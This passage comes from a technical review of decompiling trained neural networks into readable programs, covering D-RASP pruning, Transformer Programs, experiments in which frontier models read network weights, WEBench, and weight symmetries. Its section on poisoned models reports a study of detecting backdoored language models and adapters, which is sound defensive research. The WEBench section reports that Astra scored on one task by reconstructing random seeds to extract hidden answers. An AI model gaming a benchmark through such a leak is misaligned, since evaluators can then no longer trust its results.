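The table includes only the network that generalised best on each task, out of all those trained with different settings, so it does not show the success rate for a typical network. Some of the successes were also easy. For three of the nine decompiled languages, the program uses no attention, and one of those three programs is a single line that makes the same prediction for every input.

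The pattern supports an earlier theoretical conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. Until now, researchers could show that such a program existed but not that the trained network used it. The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were adding binary numbers, copying sequences with repeated tokens and deciding whether a sequence contains an even number of ones.

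A second experiment shows a looser link between generalisation and decompilability than the table suggests. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks with generalisation, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On the interleaved majority task, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On another copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

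The extracted programs were fairly stable across networks trained on the same task. All ten networks for finding the most frequent letter gave the same program, while the seven decompiled networks for copying unique tokens gave three different programs. The program can change during training. In one network that copied sequences with unique pairs of neighbouring tokens, an early program matched each of the two tokens separately and added the scores. After further training, the program instead used an MLP that combined three tokens, although the network did the task about equally well before and after.

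### When the method finds no short program

Pruning produces a range of programs for each network, and the method has failed if none of the short ones reaches 90%. Users can therefore see when it fails, which is harder with neural decompilers for binaries because they usually return plausible code whether or not it is correct.

In the five languages where a network generalised but could not be decompiled, the obstacle was layer normalisation, because replacing it with any constant changed the answers. Huang and colleagues tried pruning these networks with the original normalisation left in place, but most still needed a large share of their connections.

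They argue that these failures may occur because the networks rely on a tangle of heuristics instead of a short algorithm. Theory does predict that no program of the relevant kind exists for one of the five languages. But the method can also miss a short program that exists. It succeeded on languages of correctly nested brackets with maximum depths of two, four and twelve, but failed at a maximum depth of three, which is unlikely to need a different algorithm.

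The failures might also have come from asking the program to reproduce a network's erratic behaviour on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that, and required the programs to match them only up to 50. The method could then decompile three of the networks. It still failed on the other three, so even their correct behaviour did not reduce to a short program. The three new programs do not explain why the networks fail on longer inputs, because they do not match the networks' behaviour there.

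### What causal pruning can verify

People test decompiled C by comparing its outputs with the binary's. Causal pruning also tests the inside of the network, by replacing a part and measuring whether the answers change. The surviving program consists of parts that are enough to produce the network's answers. In the Dart study, a descriptive function name could reveal the answer, but a program obtained by pruning cannot come from such a clue.

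The check still has gaps, because it uses random inputs and accepts 90% agreement. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows how hard these gaps are to close. Somani wanted part of a network the size of GPT-2 to agree with a simple program on every prompt in a fixed list. The tasks included choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and between two kinds of closing bracket. Small circuits extracted from the network were repeatedly almost right, but made errors on prompts outside the data used to find them. For brackets, the only circuit that was always right kept all 144 attention heads.

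Somani succeeded with quotation marks by changing the network. Somani removed layer normalisation, replaced attention heads with short programs, and then adjusted only the matrices that belong to those programs. A solver proved that a circuit with three connections gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, but it also found a counterexample outside that set. The proof covers the altered network, not the original.

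In smaller experiments, Somani installed programs in a network and then retrained it. The network regained its accuracy by bypassing the programs, which appeared to explain its behaviour but no longer contributed to it. Comparing outputs would not reveal this, but switching a program off and checking whether the answers change does.

### Transformer Programs: constraining the network before training

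Friedman and colleagues earlier made conversion exact by restricting what the network could learn. In their Transformer Programs, every variable has its own place in the residual stream, as in Tracr's networks. Each attention head reads one variable for its keys, one for its queries and one for the values it copies. The head links each query value to a single key value and attends to only one position. MLPs read two variables and act as lookup tables. Every part therefore corresponds to a short piece of Python.

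These choices are all-or-nothing, but ordinary training works by small adjustments. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities over the possible choices, gradually sharpened them, and then kept the most probable choice for each part. The resulting Python program does exactly what the final network does, without pruning or a 90% threshold.

The networks reached more than 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. They reached 76% on listing tokens in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and a larger vocabulary. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks where training failed to find one.

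Programs converted exactly could also be hard to read. One for sorting up to eight tokens had about 300 lines and relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attended to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. D-RASP's sorting program has five lines and works on sequences of up to 150 tokens, although one line contains a large matrix and another contains an MLP that no primitive could replace.

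One clear advantage of Transformer Programs is that Friedman and colleagues also used them on ordinary text. Their network found names of people, places and organisations in news articles with a score of 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. Huang and colleagues tested only networks trained on a single artificial task, and think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program.

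### Could a language model do the simplifying?

A pruned D-RASP program resembles pseudo-C in that it has the right logic but contains parts a person still has to interpret, in this case matrices and MLPs. The library of primitives explained only about a third of the attention operations. A language model could propose rules for the rest, as refinement models do for pseudo-C, and the match-accuracy test could reject proposals that change the program's behaviour.

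Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried something close to this on four pretrained language models, the largest with three billion weights. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where an attention head attends in sample texts and asked for a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. Claude could revise the program once, after seeing where its predictions were good and bad. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

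Each program's score is its overlap with the head's real attention. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted values at every pair of positions, divided by the sum of the larger values. If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 and the program predicts 1 to 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the largest model.

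For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, another program from the collection fitted better than the one written for that head. Choosing from the whole collection raised the average overlap by 15 percentage points for GPT-2 and by 39 points for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The wider choice therefore accounted for more than half of TinyLlama's final 74% overlap, but less than half of GPT-2's. Decaf's search over decompiled C also gained accuracy by choosing among many candidates.

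Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the networks with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, whereas replacing only 5% to 10% of them with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%. Deleting heads is a more informative comparison. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them, so the result at that level shows mainly that the network could do without those heads. The programs had a clear advantage over deletion only when more heads were replaced.

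These programs also cover only part of what a network does. They predict where a head attends, but the original weights still determine what it copies, and all the MLPs are unchanged. The language model worked from attention patterns rather than weights. A D-RASP program would give it the matrices, already reduced to the few that matter, which may be an easier starting point. But the match-accuracy test could not check any names or comments the language model added, and a misleading name could do the same harm here as in decompiled C.

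## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5: general models that read weights

TraDe could read weights only because Thurnherr and Riesen had trained it on half a million examples. In November 2026, four MIT researchers reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general language model could read weights without such training (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). They gave the weights of small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked out what each network had learned to do. Astra also wrote and repaired networks. The researchers call this *weight-space programming*, in which a language model reads or changes weights by reasoning about what each part of a network computes, without a training loop. Within weeks, other researchers had used Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a network into Python, though that network's weights were constructed rather than learned.

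### What Astra read, and with which tools

The MIT experiments differed in how much help Astra had. The table follows Honnibal's (2026) summary in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. It lists only networks with learned weights and leaves out the experiments in which Astra wrote a network from scratch.

| Task | Weights in the network | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 correct |
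| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | A record of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 correct |
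| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

In the first three tasks, Astra received the weights as text and had no tools. For every language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights.

The last result drew the most attention, but it shows little about decompilation. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeated itself until it reached its token limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two MLPs and removed that direction by changing 0.016% of the weights. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is a form of activation steering, an established way of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra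 could therefore fix the fault without working out what the rest of the network does.

### A Breakout network turned back into Python

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the MIT work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to independently translate a network into Python. Astra had written the network for Breakout, a game where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play.

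Both models received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Each model's program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were independent random draws from real play, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 0.006%.

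The network's design made the translation easier. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero, and it uses just 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Both models also noticed that the network ignores the bricks. In outline, the program is:

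```python
landing = predict_column(ball, previous_ball)
if landing < paddle:
    move = "left"
elif landing > paddle:
    move = "right"
else:
    move = "stay"
```

The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units act as on/off switches. To see why, suppose a unit computes tanh(*w* · *d*), where *d* is the number of columns between the paddle and the landing point. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

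| Weight *w* | Output for *d* = 1 | Output for *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An `if` statement can replace a unit with a weight of 1,000, because the unit's output depends only on which side the ball will land on. With a weight of 0.08, the output also depends on the distance, and the next layer may use that information. A network trained by reinforcement learning had a median weight of 0.08 and almost no zeros. The decision units in Opus 5.5's own Breakout network fell in between, with weights of ±3, and the models could translate them exactly into rules only for board positions that can occur in the game.

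Two further tests make it unlikely that the models simply wrote a good Breakout player from the rules they were given, without reading the weights. Specification leakage of this kind affected the Dart study. In the first test, the models decompiled weaker networks, including two that scored only 14 and 1 points, and again matched every tested state. A good player written from the rules would not have reproduced those networks' mistakes. In the second, the models decompiled Astra's network correctly when the researchers told them nothing about the game. They inferred that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

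A language model constructed the weights of every decompiled network from a set of rules it had already planned, so there was a program to recover, as with Tracr's networks. People train networks for many tasks that have no obvious set of rules. When the Turing researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training the same architecture gave 96.7%.

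### Learned weights: the layout without the rules

The game-naming test did use learned weights. In the Turing replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each of four networks. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, checked the four original prompts and found they differed only in the weights, so their wording could not have revealed the game.

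The prompt made the weights much easier to interpret. Each network received a 10 × 10 board through five input channels, which the prompt labelled as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 units, so it contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, and each of those belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that combination stay close to their small starting values, so large weights mark the squares where the object has been. In Breakout, the agent's large weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

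In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to calculate the overall size of the 32 weights from each input. A heatmap of the results shows Breakout's paddle and Pac-Man's maze.

To test whether Astra could read more than this layout, the Turing researchers trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra each network three times.

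| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the "do nothing" action hits a mole | Nine holes in a grid, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | How the agent hits a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a ship that fires at it | The target on the bottom row and the moving hazards | That the ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up or down | The positions of the agent and targets | In two runs, that "up" and "down" fire; in all three, that missed shots wrap around the board |

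Astra was reading the weights rather than guessing from knowledge of a familiar game. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for less time, used only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, even though it called the game a treasure hunt.

Some of the omissions concern the game more than the network. A network can dodge bullets without any record of who fires them, so a faithful program wouldn't need one either. The Whac-A-Mole mistake is more serious for decompilation, because a program based on it would choose the wrong moves. In Astra's interpretation, the agent avoids the "do nothing" action, but the agent uses that action to hit moles.

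Astra may read layouts by treating the numbers as a picture. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave Astra the raw colour values of a small image as text, without the image's width or height. With only a file-reading tool, Astra correctly guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

A weaker model can look more reliable than it is when it is tested only a few times. Willison ran the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, and it recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in one attempt each. The Turing researchers gave the same model 132 attempts over the four games, and it was right in 50. When the weights it was given were shuffled, it was right in 17 of 116, so it was extracting some information from the real weights, but much less than Willison's runs suggested.

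### When the inputs have no useful labels

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 learned weights. The prompt labelled the inputs only as red, green and blue and did not name the classes. Opus had no tools.

It did some calculations accurately. For a network that had stopped training after three updates, it correctly inferred the number of updates from stored averages. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, it found that the outputs formed two groups, corresponding to vehicles and animals.

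Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network without changing what it could recognise. Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, evidently from memory, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, although its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled an output "frog" when that output's strongest feature responded most to trees.

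These errors resemble the plausible but wrong names in decompiled C. The structure can be right while the names come from the model's memory. Ahmed found no sign that Opus had traced the calculation from the inputs through the middle layers to the outputs, which a decompiler would have to do. However, most tests were run only once, and Opus could not use Python as it had for the Breakout network.

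### Looking for poisoned models

People could use a weight reader to find hidden behaviour before running a model. The Turing researchers tested this by giving Astra two models, or two LoRA adapters, as plain text and asking which was harmful. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing, assuming the attempts were independent.

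| Harmful version | Correct choices | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Language model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The two language models had 190 million weights each and were poisoned to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra never found the keyword and never correctly described what any harmful model or adapter did.

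The evidence Astra gave in the ten successful cases shows that a correct verdict can rest on a wrong explanation. Astra noticed that the vectors for some rarely used tokens had been trained in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The vectors had probably been trained by the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned later, Astra mostly claimed, wrongly, that somebody had trained it to stop writing early.

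The pairs also made the task easier than a real audit. The model poisoned throughout training came from a separate training run, so it differed from the clean model in many ways. An auditor with one unfamiliar model would have no clean version to compare it with.

### Objections to the MIT claims

Takehi and colleagues wrote that Astra could do far more than people or conventional algorithms could be expected to do. Goedecke disagrees, arguing that a capable human researcher could perform every task in the post, because the heatmaps make the games easy to recognise and the Qwen repair followed steps that such a researcher would have taken. A Hacker News commenter replied that the heatmaps were not so obvious. The Turing researchers accept much of the criticism but point out that a model doesn't have to be superhuman to be useful. Interpretability involves a lot of repetitive inspection, some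 of which agents could do.

Goedecke also compares editing weights with editing binaries. A language model can alter machine code, but writing and compiling source code is still better, and training is likewise the better way to change a network. This argument is good for writing weights but weaker for reading them, because analysts decompile a binary when they don't have its source code.

Honnibal objects that the post presents different techniques as a single ability. Reading a list of raw numbers and writing Python to analyse a large model are different skills, so success at both does not show that Astra has a deep understanding of weights. The distinction matters when judging what a model can read directly from weights, but using Python would be no drawback for a practical weight decompiler. Analysts also use software to examine binaries, and both models used Python to decompile the Breakout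 network.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorted the experiments by the strength of their evidence. Takehi and colleagues had tested each written game network over 1,000 games, but the evidence for reading was a few correct answers about toy networks. Maier also argued that writing a network amounts to designing a program and compiling it into weights, which does not show that a model understands weights produced by training. The post did not compare the networks with the same strategy written as ordinary code. The Turing researchers later made this comparison and found that every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Their repeated runs and shuffled weights also strengthened the evidence for reading, while the new games showed its limits.

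Maier gives Takehi and colleagues credit for releasing their complete logs, including every prompt and all the code Astra ran, which let other researchers check the claims within days.

### WEBench: where Astra fails

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on many more networks. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks, including repairing, merging and compressing small networks and answering questions about them. Astra could write Python programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It attempted each instance once and passed 83% of them.

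| What determines the correct answer | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 | 69% |

In one task, Astra succeeded by reading a program in the weights of a recurrent network. The network contained six counters, and Astra had to calculate how many steps each output would take to repeat. In a simpler case, a counter that resets every 4 steps and another that resets every 6 return to their starting positions together after 12. In the benchmark, the answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, but one permitted run showed only 1,024. Astra read the counters' periods from the weights, combined them with modular arithmetic and passed all 20 instances without running the network.

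Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had built that network with a program. Astra passed all 478 instances with constructed weights, including those whose units the researchers had shuffled and rescaled to hide the design. It also passed about three quarters of the instances with learned weights, though 241 of its 243 failures were on instances of this kind. In the other two, Astra had to write a classifier without receiving any weights.

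Among instances with learned weights, Astra failed 31% when the correct answer depended on unseen data and 6% when it did not. In decompilation, an exact program needs no data beyond the network's weights, because they completely determine the function it computes. But a short program usually has to leave something out, and the weights alone may not show which omissions matter for real inputs. D-RASP's pruning relied on sample inputs for this reason.

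In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely, Astra had relied on an assumption it had not checked properly. One task was to combine pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by changing a classifier's last layer. Astra roughly averaged the two breeds' weights in all ten attempts, and all ten failed. If a photograph of the first breed scores 10 for that breed, 4 for its partner and 8 for an unrelated breed, the averaged class scores 7 and the unrelated breed wins. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature would keep the score at 10 or above, because the features are never negative. This rule worked for eight of the ten networks. When the researchers told Astra that the features were never negative, it found the rule by itself.

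Naming was difficult here too. Astra had to match the shuffled outputs of a 12-breed classifier to the breeds, and it passed only 2 of 12 instances when given the names of three outputs or none. It had scored four out of five on an early version of this task by exploiting the files. It reconstructed the random numbers that had set the network's starting weights, then used them to recover the hidden answers. After the researchers removed this leak, it scored zero out of five.

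Later models have improved quickly. For each of ten tasks, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose the three instances on which Astra had done worst, and gave these 30 instances to seven more models. The table shows the results for the commercial models.

| Model | All 30 instances | 15 instances with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
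| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |

All five passed all nine instances with constructed weights. The three open-weight models passed only 3 of 27 attempts on those instances and at most 20% overall, although one had trouble with the required answer format. The comparison exaggerates the improvement over GPT-6 Astra because the researchers chose its worst results and did not run it again. GPT-6 Astra had passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 16 of the 17 instances that GPT-6 Astra had failed, so those failures do not show a fixed limit.

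WEBench's learned networks have at most about 400,000 weights, while *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes networks with up to 7 billion. *WeightBench* found that leading models could read small networks but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.546 on the 38 tasks that both attempted.

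### From learned weights to code

No WEBench task requires a readable program as the answer. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a case of a general language model translating a whole network with learned weights into code that matches the network's behaviour.

Astra has recovered parts of such networks. In the MIT experiment with three small text models, it used Python to identify the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three. Maier notes that interpretability researchers had already published the method it used. A decompiler could use such a finding as one line of a program, but it would still have to explain the other heads and the MLPs.

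*Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a more specialised reader, a language model with 3 billion weights, to predict what a small transformer would output for a given input. Each row of the transformer's weight matrices became one token, and every training step used a different transformer so that the reader could not memorise them. Training began with artificial problems. When it moved on to transformers with learned weights, the reader predicted 88% to 93% of outputs correctly from the start. The reader imitates running the network but does not produce a program that a person could inspect.

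The obvious next test is to repeat the Breakout decompilation on a trained network. The learned Breakout network from the MIT game-naming test is public and has a similar size and architecture to the one Astra wrote. Researchers could give the same models the same tools and compare the programs the models produce with the network on new game states.

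## How a trained network differs from a compiled binary

App developers can use a deep-learning compiler to turn a neural network's operations and weights into an ordinary executable that runs on a phone. Anyone who wants to know what such a network does must decompile both the executable and the weights inside it. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) came close to solving the problem of decompiling the executable, and its results show how much work remains on decompiling the weights.

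### Where binary decompilation stops

NeuroDeX starts from Ghidra's pseudo-C. GPT-4o identifies the operation each function performs, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. NeuroDeX then recovers the operation's settings. For example, if the pseudo-C repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408 (1/49), the function averages over 7 × 7 squares of numbers. In one of the few errors, GPT-4o took 1/169 to mean 17 × 17 squares instead of 13 × 13. Finally, NeuroDeX runs the executable to see which functions pass data to which, copies the weights out of memory and rebuilds the network in PyTorch, a standard Python library.

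Li and colleagues tried this on 96 executables made from 12 networks. After the researchers corrected a few misidentified operations, 88 of the rebuilt networks were nearly identical to the compiled ones. In the other eight, the compiler had rounded the weights to integers, and the rebuilt networks chose the same top label as the compiled ones 72% of the time on average.

NeuroDeX turns the compiled binary of VGG16, an image classifier, into a graph of 41 operations with 138 million weights. It recovers the operations, which people designed, but can only copy the weights, which training produced. The PyTorch code is short and correct, but it would look much the same if somebody had trained the network to recognise tumours instead of dogs. A weight decompiler would have to start from this code and the copied weights.

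### There may be no short program

Somebody wrote the source code of a binary, so a program of manageable length must exist, but a trained network may not have one. D-RASP found short programs only for networks that also worked on longer inputs, and not for all of those.

The facts a network has memorized are one obstacle to translating its weights into a program. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that language models store facts about as compactly as information theory allows. Suppose a network has learned a million unrelated facts, each linking a subject to one of a million possible answers. Each fact takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, so together they take about 2.5 megabytes. No program in any language can reproduce them all in much less space.

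A long program can still be readable if, for example, it consists of a large table of facts and a short routine that looks them up. Garcia and colleagues also found a formula that sets the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training, so researchers could in principle generate many pairs of fact tables and weights. But a decompiler trained on these constructed weights might not work on learned ones, which were also harder for Astra on WEBench.

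Skills that are neither a short algorithm nor a table are probably harder to translate into programs. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes recognising handwritten digits as a task with no program to compile. A trained network does this well by weighing many weak patterns in the pixels, and a faithful program might have to list them all.

### Many sets of weights for one function

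Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁ · ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *a*₂ · ReLU(*w*₂*x*)

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. All four sets of weights below give exactly the same function.

| Version | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *f*(3) | *f*(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Units swapped | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
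| First unit scaled by 10 | 10 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scaled, then swapped | −1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

Swapping units works because the network adds up their outputs, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Scaling works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* · ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*, so dividing the outgoing weights by *c* cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that replacing a unit's incoming weights **w**, bias *b* and outgoing weights **a** with *c***w**, *cb* and **a**/*c* leaves the network's function unchanged.

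A layer of *n* units can be ordered in *n*! ways. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and the 32 units in the first layer of the game networks that Astra read have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The counts for separate layers multiply. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds one free scaling factor for each hidden unit, so each ordering has infinitely many equivalent versions. Reordering preserves what a network computes with any activation function, but free scaling does not with activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

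Some networks have further symmetries. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that researchers have proved that reordering and scaling are the only symmetries under certain conditions, but do not know in general when this is so.

Attention heads have their own symmetry. A head's W_QK matrix is usually stored as two factors, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing W_Q with W_Q *M* and W_K with W_K(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ can change every stored number but leaves the product the same. D-RASP avoids this ambiguity by working with products such as *E* W_QK *E*ᵀ.

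Compilers make arbitrary choices too, such as which register holds a variable, but a given compiler makes the same choices each time. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs can reach the same function with their units in different orders. A model that reads weights must learn to ignore these differences. Atkinson's rearranged copies and W2T's standard form both deal with them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also normalises the weights first, then compares networks by their activation regions, the parts of the input space where the same units are switched on.

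The symmetries also prevent us from applying Decaf's byte comparison directly to weights. A recovered program could be exactly right even if compiling it produced weights different from the network's.

### Tolerances and proofs

A C function that returns 4 instead of 5 is wrong. A network's outputs are real numbers, and a program that gives 0.731 where the network gives 0.732 may be good enough. A claim that a program *p* is equivalent to a network *f* therefore needs three choices: a tolerance ε, a distribution *D* of inputs and an acceptable failure rate δ. The claim is then that, for inputs drawn from *D*,

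P(|*f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For networks with numerical outputs, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) ignored differences below 0.05. Huang and colleagues compared only the most probable tokens and set δ at 10%. Comparing only the most probable tokens can be too strict or too lenient. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an error of 0.02 changes the answer, but if they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, an error of 0.3 goes unnoticed.

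Rounding makes exactly equal outputs unrealistic even between two copies of one network. In one of the NeuroDeX experiments, the rebuilt classifier gave different scores from the executable and agreed with its label on only 96.4% of inputs, but it matched the label of the original, uncompiled model on every input. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch with the executable mainly to precision lost in compilation.

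With formal verification, we can prove that a network and a program are equivalent instead of comparing them on sampled inputs. In the absolute-value network, each unit is either on or off, and the function is a straight line as long as neither unit switches. For positive *x*, only the first unit is on, and the output is *x*. For negative *x*, only the second is on, and the output is −*x*. At zero, the output is 0, so the network equals `abs(x)` for every real number.

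A network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is over four billion for 32 units. Solvers can skip the many impossible patterns, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Faster methods calculate bounds instead. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, since the two units are never on together and the real maximum is 1. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are almost useless.

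Verifiers can therefore prove complete equivalence for small networks. For larger image classifiers, they mostly prove local facts, such as that no tiny change to one photograph will change its label. Transformers are harder because softmax and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. Somani's proof for a modified network the size of GPT-2 covered one choice between two tokens on 1,280 prompts, which is far from proving that a program matches a language model on any text a user might type. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also not cover rounding in the software that runs the network.

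### Neurons as units of meaning

A decompiler can translate a binary one function at a time because calls and returns usually show where each function begins and ends. The most obvious unit in a network is the neuron, a hidden unit of an MLP, but for several years most interpretability researchers thought it was the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, so that one neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts.

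Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these jobs were unrelated.

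In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate a model's activations into interpretable parts.

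The number of neurons is a more serious obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts ("experts") of a model with 35 billion weights, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number:

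| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million weights | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion weights | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

A program with one line for each of these neurons would have 286,000 lines for a single token, and other tokens would need different neurons. The same study found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a shared part that they had left untouched.

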